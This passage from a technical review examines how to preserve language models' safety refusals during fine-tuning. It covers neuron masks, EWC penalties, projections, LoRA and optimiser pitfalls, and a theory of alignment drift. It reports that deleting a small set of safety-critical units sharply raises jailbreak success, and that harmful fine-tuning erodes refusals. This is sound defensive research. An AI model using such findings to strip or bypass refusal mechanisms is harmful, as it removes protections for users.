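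Holding the selected neurons at the activation levels they reach on harmful requests makes the model refuse. Doing this with 1,000 filtered neurons lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a test of conversation quality from 6.6 to 5.2 out of 10. Doing it with 10,811 neurons that a classifier had selected without the exam-question filter lowered the score to 4.1. The comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because the number of neurons also differs. But the fall to 5.2 suggests that even the filtered neurons were not specific to safety.

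### How much the mask depends on the examples

If a model has a definite set of safety weights, different collections of harmful requests should lead to roughly the same set. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten reference sets. They compared the ten resulting masks by dividing the number of weights in all of them by the number in at least one, so identical masks would score 1.

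In Llama-2-7B-chat, agreement between the masks for the top 1% of SNIP scores was 0.29, and subtracting the top 2% of utility weights lowered it to 0.18. Wanda's masks agreed more, at 0.57 to 0.72 depending on the cut-off, but subtracting utility weights reduced this to between 0.27 and 0.35. Much of the agreement between Wanda's masks therefore came from weights that serve general ability.

These figures may understate how stable the masks are, because a weight missing from just one of the ten doesn't count as shared. If the masks are equal in size, a result of 0.29 could mean that anywhere from 31% to 80% of each mask is common to all ten.

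The source of the examples clearly affected the overlap. Nine of the ten sets were samples from one collection, and the tenth came from elsewhere. In a test that selected whole neurons in Llama-3-8B, adding the last of the nine similar sets reduced the overlap by 3%, while adding the outside set last reduced it by 24%. A developer who checks a mask only by resampling the same collection could therefore overestimate its stability.

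The masks also depended on the kind of harm in the reference data. When each reference set covered a single topic, such as drugs or cybercrime, SNIP and Wanda masks from different sets overlapped more if the requests were closer in meaning, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. Drawing reference requests from several collections and many kinds of harm should reduce this dependence. Li, Su and colleagues did not test whether these differences between masks affect how well they protect refusals.

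### Four types of unit

Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, extended the comparison of safety and utility to every neuron and channel in a model, which they call units. They computed activation-variance scores for each unit on a safety set and a utility set. They classified units with the lowest combined scores as redundant, those with a much higher safety score as safety-critical, those with a much higher utility score as utility-critical, and the rest as complex.

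| Type of unit | Contributes to | Share of Llama-2-7B-chat | Share of Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | Safety only | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Utility-critical | General ability only | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| Complex | Both | 70.6% | about 85% |
| Redundant | Neither | 14.8% | 6.6% |

Li and Kim chose the cut-offs by deleting groups of different sizes and measuring what the model lost, so the share of units in each group depends partly on their tests. Deleting the safety-critical units from Llama-2-7B-chat lowered average accuracy only from 58.3% to 56.9%, but raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 18% to 84%. When the model also had a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, the ASR rose only from 3% to 19%. With that help, the remaining units could evidently still produce most refusals. The system prompt helped Llama-3-8B-Instruct far less, and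 its ASR rose from 2% to 80%.

In Llama-2-7B-chat, the safety-critical units make up less than 2% of the units that contribute to safety, so freezing them alone leaves the rest free to change. For example, if training alters the units that help the model recognise fraud, the frozen units may no longer receive the signal that leads to a refusal. But freezing the complex units as well would freeze about 72% of the model, leaving 28% for learning the new task.

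The figure of 98% probably overstates the gap in protection, because Li and Kim classed units as complex when they fitted none of the other groups, without showing that each one matters to refusals. As a compromise, they tried freezing the safety-critical units and the top 6% of the complex ones. When they froze units, they also doubled the number of passes through the training data to bring the training loss down to the level of ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that freezing slows learning.

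Set difference suits deletion experiments better than protection. In a deletion experiment, the researcher wants to break refusals while leaving the rest of the model working, so excluding shared weights makes sense. A protective mask has to keep refusals working, and they may depend on those shared weights.

### Evidence against a separate safety region

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked whether safety occupies its own directions in a model's weights. For five models from the Llama and Qwen families, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned version's, then ordered the directions of this difference by how far alignment had moved the weights along each one. If the top directions were specific to safety, they should matter more to harmful training than to useful training.

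In one test, researchers fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. The full change in weights raised Qwen-2.5 1.5B's mathematics accuracy from 47% to 60% and its harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.16 on a five-point scale. Keeping only the part of the change along the top half of the alignment directions gave 55% and 1.80, retaining more of both increases than an equal number of random directions, which gave 52% and 1.68. Removing the part along the alignment directions lowered both mathematics accuracy and harmfulness.

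The result was less clear for the largest Qwen model. Mathematics accuracy was 75% along both the alignment directions and the random ones, but harmfulness was 1.60 along the alignment directions and 1.48 along the random ones. This is a slight sign of separation between safety and mathematical ability, though the model's mathematics had little room to improve.

Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how far the main directions of different updates overlapped. The updates from harmful and useful fine-tuning overlapped more with each other than the harmful update did with the alignment update. This may be partly because both fine-tuning runs started from the same aligned model, while the models' developers had produced the alignment update with other data and methods. The models' hidden states for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with those for harmless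 prompts.

These results are compatible with the deletion experiments, because a small group of weights can be necessary for refusals and nearly irrelevant to multiple-choice tests even if harmful and useful training change the model in much the same directions. The overlap during training is the more serious problem for a safeguard, because a constraint that blocks movement along supposed safety directions will also block useful learning, and harmful changes can still occur along the directions it leaves open.

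### Backup neurons

When part of a network, such as a neuron, stops working, other parts that had little effect before can take over its role. Researchers call this self-repair. A search that tests neurons only in the intact model can miss these backups.

Li, Zhang and colleagues searched repeatedly for neurons that contribute to refusal. They used a classifier to narrow about a million neurons down to roughly 2,000 candidates. They then set each candidate in turn to its average value on harmless requests and kept those for which this lowered the probability of refusal by more than chance would explain. They silenced all the confirmed neurons before repeating the whole search, for three rounds in total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in the successive rounds. Across the ten models, the first round accounted for between 38% and 78% of the total.

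A mask based on one round of scoring could therefore leave many backups unfrozen. Fine-tuning might change these backups while the main neurons still work, so they could not take over if the main neurons later stopped receiving the right input. Backups could also help the safeguard by preserving refusals when the mask misses a main neuron. Li, Su and colleagues suggest that similar compensation could limit the value of freezing any fixed region.

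### Text, images and audio

Li, Zhang and colleagues ran the same search on refusals prompted by harmful images, pairing every image with the same neutral question so that only the image was harmful. They found 48 to 130 safety neurons per model for text, but only 0 to 9 for images. Silencing the text neurons lowered refusals of directly harmful questions by 43 percentage points on average, while silencing the image neurons changed them by about 1 point. Silencing the text neurons also lowered refusals by 20 points when only the image was harmful.

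They also looked for directions in the hidden states that separate harmful from harmless inputs. For text, removing five directions had nearly the full effect on refusals. For images, the effect kept growing until about 50 were removed, which suggests that image safety is spread too widely for a small mask to cover.

In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found more neurons shared between types of input. They applied set difference separately to text, image and audio data, then kept only the neurons that appeared in all three results. Silencing these shared neurons raised average ASR from 29% to 45% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 28% to 47% in VITA-1.5, with no loss of general ability on their test. Silencing the same number of random neurons raised ASR by about 1 percentage point.

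Yu and colleagues selected the top 3% of neurons in each layer by activity and tested the shared neurons as a group, whereas Li, Zhang and colleagues counted a neuron only if it had a measurable effect on its own. A group can matter even if none of its neurons has a measurable effect alone. Yu and colleagues also paired their images with varying text, so some of the shared neurons may respond to the wording.

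Both results suggest that a mask built from text refusals would protect some but not all refusals of harmful images. Language may affect the overlap too. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports moderate overlap between safety neurons across languages and types of input, with greater dependence on language-specific neurons when the danger is mainly in the image.

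## Using the scores to freeze, penalise or project updates

Once every parameter has a score, the training program needs a rule that turns the scores into limits on how the parameters can change. A mask, a penalty and a projection each guarantee something different about the parameters, but none directly guarantees that the protected behaviour will be preserved.

### The three update rules

In the formulas below, g is the gradient of the new task's loss, η is the learning rate, and θ⋆ᵢ is the value of parameter i before the new training.

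A hard mask gives each parameter a number bᵢ, which is 0 for a frozen parameter and 1 for a free one:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η bᵢ gᵢ

Frozen parameters keep exactly their old values, however long the training lasts and however large the gradients are. Free parameters can move any distance.

EWC's quadratic penalty instead pulls every parameter back towards its old value:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η [gᵢ + λFᵢ(θᵢ − θ⋆ᵢ)]

A parameter stops moving when the two terms in the brackets cancel, at a distance of |gᵢ|/(λFᵢ) from its old value. A large enough gradient can therefore move any parameter, but the penalty limits the total estimated harm to the old task, ½ΣFᵢ(θᵢ − θ⋆ᵢ)². If training lowers the combined loss, this estimate cannot exceed the improvement on the new task divided by λ. The true harm can be larger if the scores are wrong.

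Projection protects directions, which can combine many parameters. If the columns of a matrix U are the protected directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the rule is

θ ← θ − η(g − UUᵀg)

Projection prevents the model from moving along protected directions but lets it move any distance along the others. If the protected directions are the gradients of the loss on the reference examples, a very small step barely changes that loss. Larger movements can still raise it, because the gradients change as the model moves. A mask is a projection in which each protected direction is a single parameter. Several methods designed to protect against harmful training data use the more general form.

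### A worked example

Suppose two parameters start at 0 and the new task's loss is ½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½(θ₂ − 1)², which is lowest when both equal 1. Their importance scores for the old task are 9 and 0.1, so moving them raises the old task's loss by ½(9θ₁² + 0.1θ₂²). With a penalty of weight λ, each parameter settles at 1/(1 + λFᵢ), where Fᵢ is its importance score.

| Rule | θ₁ | θ₂ | Harm to old task | Remaining new-task loss |
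|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free training | 1 | 1 | 4.55 | 0 |
| EWC, λ = 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.990 | 1.30 | 0.112 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.086 | 0.409 |
| EWC, λ = 2 | 0.053 | 0.833 | 0.047 | 0.463 |
| EWC, λ = 10 | 0.011 | 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.614 |
| First parameter frozen | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

EWC with λ = 1 avoids 98% of the harm and still cuts the new task's loss from 1 to below 0.5. Freezing the first parameter does slightly less harm but leaves a higher loss on the new task. With λ = 2, the penalty does better than freezing on both tasks, because it lets the important parameter move a little and holds the other back a little. When the losses are bowl-shaped and the scores are exact, some value of λ always does at least as well as any choice of parameters to freeze.

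The mask is safer when the new task's gradients are larger than expected. If the new loss were 100 times as steep, the first parameter would reach 0.85 under EWC with λ = 2, and the harm would rise to 3.28. With the mask, the harm would stay at 0.05.

A weak penalty can have almost no effect. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, took a small image network that could recognise 100 kinds of pictures and trained it to read house numbers. Accuracy on the old pictures fell to 6.1% with EWC and 6.0% with ordinary training. Both versions read about 93.7% of the digits correctly, so the penalty hardly restricted the new learning either. A larger λ might have preserved more of the old accuracy.

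In the table's example the two parameters do not interact, so freezing the first is the same as projecting out its direction. Now suppose that the old loss has a curvature of 9 when the parameters move together and 0.1 when they move in opposite directions, and that the new loss is lowest at θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1. Projecting out only the direction in which they move together still lets both parameters reach these values, which raises the old loss by 0.1. A mask based on individual scores cannot distinguish the parameters, because both score 4.55. If it freezes only the first, the second still moves to −1 and the old loss rises by 2.275. That is about 23 times the increase from freezing neither, because the first parameter can no longer move to compensate for the second.

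### Single weights, columns, rows and layers

A mask can freeze single weights or whole groups. In a layer that computes y = Wx, each row of W holds all the weights that produce one output, and each column holds all the weights that multiply one input.

Freezing a row of W fixes an output, but freezing a column does not. Suppose the rows are (1, 2) and (3, 4) and both inputs are 1, so the outputs are 3 and 7. If training freezes the first column and adds 0.1 to each weight in the second column, both outputs change, to 3.1 and 7.1. If it instead freezes the first row and adds 0.1 to each weight in the second row, the first output stays at 3 and the second becomes 7.2.

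| Frozen unit | What stays fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Single weight | The effect of one input on one output | That output, through its other weights |
| Column | The effect of one input on every output | Every output, through the other inputs |
| Row (a neuron's incoming weights) | One output, if the inputs stay the same | The inputs |
| Layer | All the layer's outputs, if its inputs stay the same | The inputs, if earlier layers train |
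| Everything up to a given layer | The hidden states up to that layer, for any text | All later processing |

Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, froze columns of weights while adapting English chat models to new languages. They ran OLMo 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on 500 examples from each model's original instruction training to give every weight a Wanda score. They then added up the scores in each column and froze the half of the columns in each matrix with the highest totals. After that, they trained a separate copy for each of five languages (Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo) on 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text.

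Freezing the columns preserved most of the original behaviour. On English safety tests, where higher is better, the 7B model's average score fell from 85.1 to 85.0, compared with 79.7 after training every weight. The 13B model's fell from 82.1 to 80.5, compared with 73.7. The 7B model's average performance on chat and instruction-following tests fell by 5.9%, compared with 34.1% without freezing and 18.2% when the frozen columns were chosen at random. It also did slightly better than the fully trained model on all four kinds of test in the new languages.

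Yamaguchi and colleagues compared units of freezing on the 7B model and Igbo, using Wanda scores each time.

| Test | Before training | Columns | Rows | Single weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (%) | 67.5 | 67.0 | 54.8 | 45.7 |
| Chat, win rate against GPT-4 (%) | 32.6 | 25.0 | 11.3 | 7.7 |
| School mathematics (%) | 79.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| English safety tests | 85.1 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 82.9 |
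| English-to-Igbo translation score | 23.0 | 37.1 | 36.9 | 38.3 |

Columns clearly did best on chat and instructions. The safety scores are much closer together, and even training every weight left the Igbo model at 81.6, so this comparison is weaker evidence of which unit best protects refusals.

Yamaguchi and colleagues' explanation of the result is wrong. They write that freezing a column leaves the corresponding output unchanged, and that freezing a row does not protect any complete output. But they define a column as the weights attached to one input feature, so an output is kept unchanged by freezing a row, not a column.

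Aguilar's analysis suggests a better explanation. If training changes a weight by δ, the layer's output changes by δ times the input, whatever the size of the weight. The same change to a weight therefore affects the output most where the input is large, so freezing the columns with the most active inputs prevents the largest changes in output. Wanda scores for single weights also depend on the size of the weight, so a mask based on them can leave small weights on very active inputs free to change. Adding up the scores in each column evens out these differences in size.

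An ablation by Yamaguchi and colleagues fits this explanation. When they ranked columns by average squared input alone, ignoring the weights, English test performance fell by 4.3%, compared with 4.0% for columns chosen by Wanda score. If the explanation is right, single weights did badly in their comparison because of the score, not because they are the wrong unit to freeze.

### Frozen weights with changing inputs

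Even a completely frozen neuron can behave differently after training if its inputs change. Aguilar tested how much this matters in the image network that learned to read house numbers. He froze the 70% of its neurons that contributed most to the next layer. In one version he also cut every connection from a trainable neuron to a frozen one, so training could not change the frozen neurons' inputs.

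The network kept 57.3% accuracy on the old pictures with the connections cut, but only 5.6% with them intact, although the frozen weights stayed fixed in both cases. Both versions learned the digits to about 81% accuracy. The choice of neurons also mattered, since isolating a randomly chosen set kept only 8.7%. Training the whole network at one-twentieth of the learning rate kept 32.6%, with similar accuracy on the digits, and did better than isolation when Aguilar froze only 40% of the neurons. Tests of freezing should therefore include a lower learning rate as a comparison.

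Parts of a language model cannot be isolated this cleanly. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention part that moves information between positions in the text and a feed-forward part that processes each position separately. Both parts read from and add to a shared running vector called the residual stream, so a change in an early layer can affect every later one.

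For this case Aguilar proposed a score called drift-value, which estimates how much a small change to each weight would disturb the model's later calculations. For the weight in row i and column j, it is

rᵢ² × average of xⱼ²

where xⱼ is the input and rᵢ measures how strongly output i affects what the feed-forward part adds to the residual stream. The score needs no gradients, only one run of the model on some text.

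Aguilar taught Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, 150 invented facts. He measured how well it kept its old abilities by its lowest accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give about 25%. He froze all the attention parts in every run except the one that trained everything. In the runs that used a score, he also froze about 35% of the feed-forward weights.

| What Aguilar froze | Lowest accuracy after training |
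|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.3% |
| Attention only | 35.6% |
| Attention and top weights by Wanda | 45.8% |
| Attention and top columns by Wanda | 48.7% |
| Attention and top weights by drift-value | 50.2% |
| Attention and top weights by Fisher information | 51.1% |

The model started at 57.7% and learned about 99% of the facts in every run. The last three results are too close to rank by Aguilar's threshold, but they support the idea that single weights work well as a unit when their scores measure sensitivity to movement. Freezing the same number of random feed-forward weights gave 42.6%, so choosing weights by drift-value added 7.6 percentage points.

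In a separate test, Aguilar computed drift-value from random tokens instead of English prompts, and the mask worked just as well, at 50.3% against 50.0%. The score evidently identified weights that matter to the model's processing in general, so a mask based on it may not protect refusals, which none of these tests measured.

A developer can avoid much of this trade-off by freezing the whole original model and adding new parts. Aguilar taught an image transformer to recognise three-dimensional shapes, using a high learning rate to make forgetting severe. With the drift-value mask, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 72.8% to 44.0%. When Aguilar instead froze the original model, widened each feed-forward part by 10%, and trained only the added units and the parts needed to read the shapes, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only to 72.5%. This version recognised 86.8% of the shapes, compared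 with 88.2% for the mask.

### Training a few rows or freezing a band of layers

*LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) freezes nearly all weights and trains only the least important rows of one matrix in each layer. This matrix is the down-projection, the last one in the feed-forward part, and each of its rows produces one number that the layer adds to the residual stream.

LoKI scores these rows on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects. For each question, it scales a row's contribution from zero to its full size in seven steps and averages the gradients from those steps. This accounts for larger changes than a single gradient at the current weights can measure. Within each layer, LoKI picks the lowest-scoring rows for each question and trains the rows it picked most often. Scoring Llama-3.1-8B takes about ten seconds per question on a single consumer graphics card, and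 a developer needs to do it only once per model.

Wang and colleagues train the same number of rows in every layer. They found that the highest- and lowest-scoring rows cluster in the same layers, so ranking rows across the whole model would concentrate training there. In their experiments, this uneven allocation made forgetting worse. They report that equal allocation preserved general abilities better than other efficient fine-tuning methods, with task performance close to or above that of full fine-tuning.

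LoKI guarantees that if a layer's input stays the same, every frozen row in that layer produces exactly the same number as before, because the attention part and the earlier feed-forward matrices are all frozen. But the trained rows still change the input to later layers. To protect refusals, LoKI would need to score the rows on refusals as well as on exam questions.

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a small set of neighbouring layers in the middle of aligned models is crucial for telling malicious queries from normal ones. Its method, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), freezes these layers and trains the rest. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists the frozen layers as 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B-chat and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini, which have 32 layers each, and 6 to 11 in gemma-2b-it,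 which has 18.

SPPFT largely preserved refusals in its original tests, which used ordinary instructions and data containing a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. But the layers below the frozen band still train, so its inputs can change, and the layers above it can learn to process its outputs differently. When Lee and colleagues trained models on directly harmful examples, freezing the published bands preserved refusals no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

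### Masks and penalties with LoRA

A mask over single weights does not carry over to LoRA's two small added matrices, A and B, because each of their entries affects many entries of the product AB. In the smallest case, A has one column (a₁, a₂), B has one row (b₁, b₂), and the product is

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | a₁b₁ | a₁b₂ |
| Row 2 | a₂b₁ | a₂b₂ |

To keep the first weight unchanged, either a₁ must be zero, which freezes the whole first row, or b₁ must be zero, which freezes the whole first column. Larger adapters have more freedom, but an adapter with 65,000 trainable numbers generally cannot meet separate constraints on millions of weights and still learn much. The program could instead multiply the computed product by the mask, but handling a full-sized matrix would lose part of LoRA's memory saving.

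Whole rows and columns are easier to freeze. Keeping a row of A at zero freezes the same row of the original matrix, and keeping a column of B at zero freezes the same column. The column masks of Yamaguchi and colleagues could therefore work with LoRA, and Wang and colleagues combine LoRA with LoKI's row selection.

Directly scoring the entries of LoRA's matrices A and B fails at the start of training. One matrix normally starts at zero, so that their product is zero and the model is unchanged. Each matrix's gradient has the other matrix as a factor, so every entry of the non-zero matrix has a gradient of zero. Its Fisher scores would therefore all be zero, and the whole matrix would be treated as unimportant.

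A penalty avoids these problems if it applies to the product AB, which is exactly how far the original weights have moved. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, use this approach in a method called AlignGuard-LoRA. They compute a Fisher matrix F, take the m directions in which it is largest, and form the projection P = UUᵀ from them. This splits the movement into a part that they treat as critical to alignment, P(AB), and a remainder for the new task. The main penalty is

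λ_A ‖F^½ P(AB)‖²

which adds up the squared movement in each critical direction, weighted by its Fisher information. Although the formula contains a projection, the critical part can still move, at a price. Further terms stabilise the remainder and discourage the two parts from changing the same weights.

Das and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model on 10,000 one-line prompts, half of them harmful. They report that AlignGuard-LoRA reduced the loss of alignment by up to 50% compared with standard fine-tuning, while average scores on general language tasks stayed within a few points of full fine-tuning. The 50% figure is the best result on one model, and the results were sensitive to the penalty strengths and the number of protected directions.

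Another weakness is that Das and colleagues compute the Fisher matrix from the loss on the new task, so its largest directions are the ones that matter most for that task. They found that even small movements along these directions damaged refusals, which suggests some overlap with the directions that refusals need. A Fisher matrix computed from refusals would identify the directions refusals need more directly, and would probably restrict the new learning less.

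### Choosing the frozen share or λ

The right share to freeze depends on how much the model has to learn. When Yamaguchi and colleagues varied the share from 0 to 87.5%, the Igbo model's English abilities generally improved as the share rose, but its Igbo got worse, with exam scores dropping sharply beyond 37.5%. They recommend freezing half the columns by default, at least 60% when the old abilities matter more, and less than 40% when the new language matters more.

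Learning Aguilar's 150 facts required far fewer trainable weights. Freezing 20%, 35% or 50% of the feed-forward weights by drift-value left the lowest test accuracy at 47.4%, 50.0% and 51.8% respectively, and the model learned about 99% of the facts each time. The advantage over a random mask shrank from 8.6 to 4.7 percentage points as the frozen share rose from 20% to 50%.

Aguilar also offers a rough way to judge whether choosing the weights carefully is worth the effort. It starts with the accuracy the model loses on the old tests when it is trained with only attention frozen. Freezing a random share f of the feed-forward weights should recover about f times that loss, and choosing them by drift-value should recover roughly another third of it. For a loss of 10 points and a share of 35%, that means about 3.5 points from freezing at random and 3.2 more from choosing by drift-value. Across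 15 combinations of model and settings, the extra gain from choosing by drift-value was between 20% and 46% of the loss. He fitted the rule to multiple-choice accuracy, so it may not hold for refusals.

The penalty strength λ works like an adjustable cut-off. In the worked example, where the new loss has a curvature of 1, a parameter moves half as far as it would without the penalty when λFᵢ equals 1. Parameters with scores well above 1/λ barely move, and those with scores well below it move almost freely. A new loss with higher curvature raises this cut-off, so a λ that worked for one task can be too weak for the next. Developers usually have to try several values, and they should compare them on a separate set of refusals, because a value chosen on the refusals used for scoring or the final test may suit only those examples.

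### Optimisers and rounding

Setting a weight's gradient to zero does not always freeze the weight, because weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can still change it. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe setting the gradients of frozen columns to zero, and they trained for 12,208 steps with a weight decay of 0.01 and a peak learning rate of 0.00005. If the decay also applied to the frozen columns, it could have shrunk them by about 0.3%, a small change that would mean they were not strictly frozen. Weight decay also works against EWC, because it pulls weights towards zero while EWC pulls them towards their old values.

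If a program freezes a weight partway through training by setting its gradient to zero, momentum can keep the weight moving. The Adam optimiser moves each weight according to a running average of recent gradients, and with the usual settings this average shrinks by only 10% per step once the gradient is zero. A weight that had been moving steadily will travel about as far as it would in nine more ordinary steps.

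Adam can also undo a projection. Suppose the protected direction is (1, 1, 1) and the projected gradient is (2, −1, −1), whose entries add up to zero. On its first step Adam divides each entry by its own size, which gives (1, −1, −1). These entries add up to −1, so the step moves the model along the protected direction. The program should therefore apply the projection to the finished step instead of the gradient. For a mask, it can save a copy of the frozen weights and restore them after each step. Aguilar did this in his full-precision runs and checked that the frozen weights were bit-for-bit identical before and after training.

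Rounding can also have the opposite effect and freeze weights that should be trainable. Many developers store weights in bf16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. For weights between 0.031 and 0.063, neighbouring values are about 0.00024 apart, so an update of 0.0001 is lost to rounding. Aguilar estimates that, at that step size, ordinary rounding cancels typical updates to 35% of the feed-forward weights in Qwen3-1.7B.

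The rounding method can affect the results as much as the mask does. Aguilar trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with the drift-value mask, using either ordinary bf16 rounding or a random rounding method that preserves small updates on average. The model learned 98.9% of the facts both times, but its lowest accuracy on the old tests was 62.5% with ordinary rounding and 52.4% with random rounding. LoRA reached 57.2% with ordinary rounding, so whether the mask did better than LoRA depended on the rounding method used with the mask.

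## Whether scores taken at the start stay valid during training

Masks, penalties and fixed projections all rely on scores taken before the new training begins. Those scores can become inaccurate as training proceeds. Training can also reroute the behaviour through free parameters, even if their scores stay accurate. Recomputing the scores can help with the first problem but does much less to prevent the second.

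### Staleness and rerouting in two small examples

Suppose a model has two parameters and outputs θ₁ + θ₂². The target output on the old task is 0, and the loss on that task is half the squared output. Each parameter's score is the squared derivative of the output with respect to that parameter, which equals its Fisher information if the output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1.

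Both parameters start at zero, where θ₁ scores 1 and θ₂ scores 0. A mask that can freeze only one parameter therefore freezes θ₁ and leaves θ₂ free to move. EWC would not restrain θ₂ either, because its penalty multiplies the movement by a score of zero. The table shows what happens if the new task then pushes θ₂ upwards.

| θ₂ | Output | Old loss | Score of θ₁ | Score of θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
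| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |

The score of zero for θ₂ was correct at the start, since a tiny change to θ₂ there hardly changes the output. At θ₂ = 0.5 the two parameters matter equally, and beyond that point the mask freezes the one that matters less.

To illustrate rerouting, suppose instead that the output is the product θ₁θ₂ and the old task requires an output of 1. The parameters start at θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = 2. Each parameter's score is the square of the other's value, so θ₁ scores 4, θ₂ scores 0.25, and the mask again freezes θ₁. If training on the new task reduces θ₂ to 0, the output falls to 0 and the old behaviour is lost, even though θ₁ has not changed.

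Here θ₂'s score remains valid at 0.25 throughout training, and the quadratic estimate based on it, ½ × 0.25 × 2², equals the true loss of 0.5. The problem is that a mask lets a low-scoring parameter move any distance. A penalty would at least have discouraged the movement.

Rescoring would come late in this case. The score of θ₁ shrinks as θ₂ shrinks, but the ranking reverses only once θ₂ drops below 0.5, when the output has already fallen from 1 to 0.25.

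Real training can produce both failures at once. Rescoring the free parameters is one way to tell them apart. If their scores have risen a lot, the mask is out of date. If the behaviour has disappeared but the scores have barely changed, training has rerouted the behaviour.

### The alignment instability condition

Springer and colleagues make the most general argument that protection fixed at the start will fail. They consider one skill at a time, such as refusing harmful requests, and assume that the model is already optimal at it. They measure damage as the fall in the average log-probability of the right responses. Their alignment instability condition has three parts:

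1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** Nearly all the Fisher information for the skill lies along a few directions in parameter space, so movement along these directions does much more harm than movement along others.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** At the start, the gradient of the new task has almost no component along the sensitive directions. The first updates look safe.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As the model moves, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. If g is the gradient of the new loss at the start and H its Hessian, the turning depends on the product Hg. The condition requires the part of Hg along the sensitive directions, weighted by the square root of the Fisher information, to have a length of at least γ.

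The argument then expands the path of training in powers of time, where time t is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. After time t, the parameters have moved by

−t g + (t²/2) H g + terms of order t³

The first term is nearly harmless because of the initial orthogonality. Through curvature coupling, the second term adds a weighted movement of at least γt²/2 along the sensitive directions. The damage is about half the square of that movement, or γ²t⁴/8, so training for twice as long does sixteen times the damage.

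A two-parameter example shows how training can begin to change a parameter that it leaves alone at first. Suppose the old output is θ₁, with a target of 0, and the new loss is −θ₂ + 2θ₁θ₂. At the origin the gradient is (0, −1), so training initially raises θ₂ and leaves θ₁ unchanged. Once θ₂ is positive, lowering θ₁ also reduces the new loss. After a short time t, θ₂ is about t and θ₁ is about −t². The old loss, θ₁²/2, is then about 0.00005 at t = 0.1 and 0.0008 at t = 0.2.

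Springer and colleagues think this law explains why refusals can seem to collapse suddenly. A quantity that grows with the fourth power of time stays too small to notice at first and then rises steeply.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies to gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and no constraints. Freezing parameters adds a constraint, which changes the path training takes. In the two-parameter case, freezing θ₁ keeps it at zero, and the old loss never rises however strong the coupling is.

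The same holds for projection in general. If the training program removes the sensitive directions from every update, it also removes the movement that curvature would have caused along them. Springer and colleagues write that projecting updates away from sensitive directions gives only temporary protection unless the program keeps recomputing those directions. Their theorem applies to a safeguard that checks only whether the first updates look safe, so it does not establish this claim about projection. It may partly apply to a mask over single parameters, because a sensitive direction usually combines frozen parameters with free ones. EWC's penalty is an intermediate case because it reduces the drift without preventing it.

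A fixed projection can still fail if the sensitive directions rotate. In the θ₁ + θ₂² example, the sensitive direction is (1, 2θ₂). It points along θ₁ at the start, but has turned 45 degrees towards θ₂ when θ₂ reaches 0.5, and 63 degrees when θ₂ reaches 1. At that point, a projection that removes only movement along θ₁ still allows movement along θ₂, which changes the function's value twice as fast.

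In an appendix, Springer and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far the sensitive directions can rotate, assuming that the Fisher matrix changes at most in proportion to how far the parameters move. They subtract a correction for this rotation from the predicted drift, and find that drift still occurs if the rotation is mild enough. They do not show that rotation happens in a language model, or that it would make a fixed projection fail.

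The other gap is the error in the quadratic approximation. In the θ₁ + θ₂² example, the Fisher information at the origin implies that moving θ₂ leaves the loss unchanged. The true loss is ½θ₂⁴, all of which the approximation omits, so no projection built from the starting Fisher matrix could have accounted for it.

This neglected part also undermines the fourth-power law. The proof shows that the damage is at least a term in t⁴ minus an error that may be as large as order t³. When t is small, the error can be larger than the t⁴ term (at t = 0.1, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001), so the lower bound may be negative and not guarantee any damage.

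The law can fail, for example when the old output is θ₁ + θ₂² and the new loss is −θ₂ + 2θ₁θ₂. All three parts of the condition hold, and θ₁ drifts to about −t² as the theorem predicts. But θ₂² rises by about t², so the two changes nearly cancel. The old loss grows with the eighth power of time, and at t = 0.2 it is about 600 times smaller than the law predicts. Such close cancellation is unlikely in a real model, but the example shows that the condition guarantees drift along the original directions without guaranteeing damage.

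So the argument is a good reason to distrust an unconstrained run whose first updates look harmless, but it is a weaker argument against a constraint that the program enforces at every step.

### What Springer and colleagues measured

Their experiments check two things, whether the Fisher information is concentrated and whether overlap with its main directions goes along with harm.

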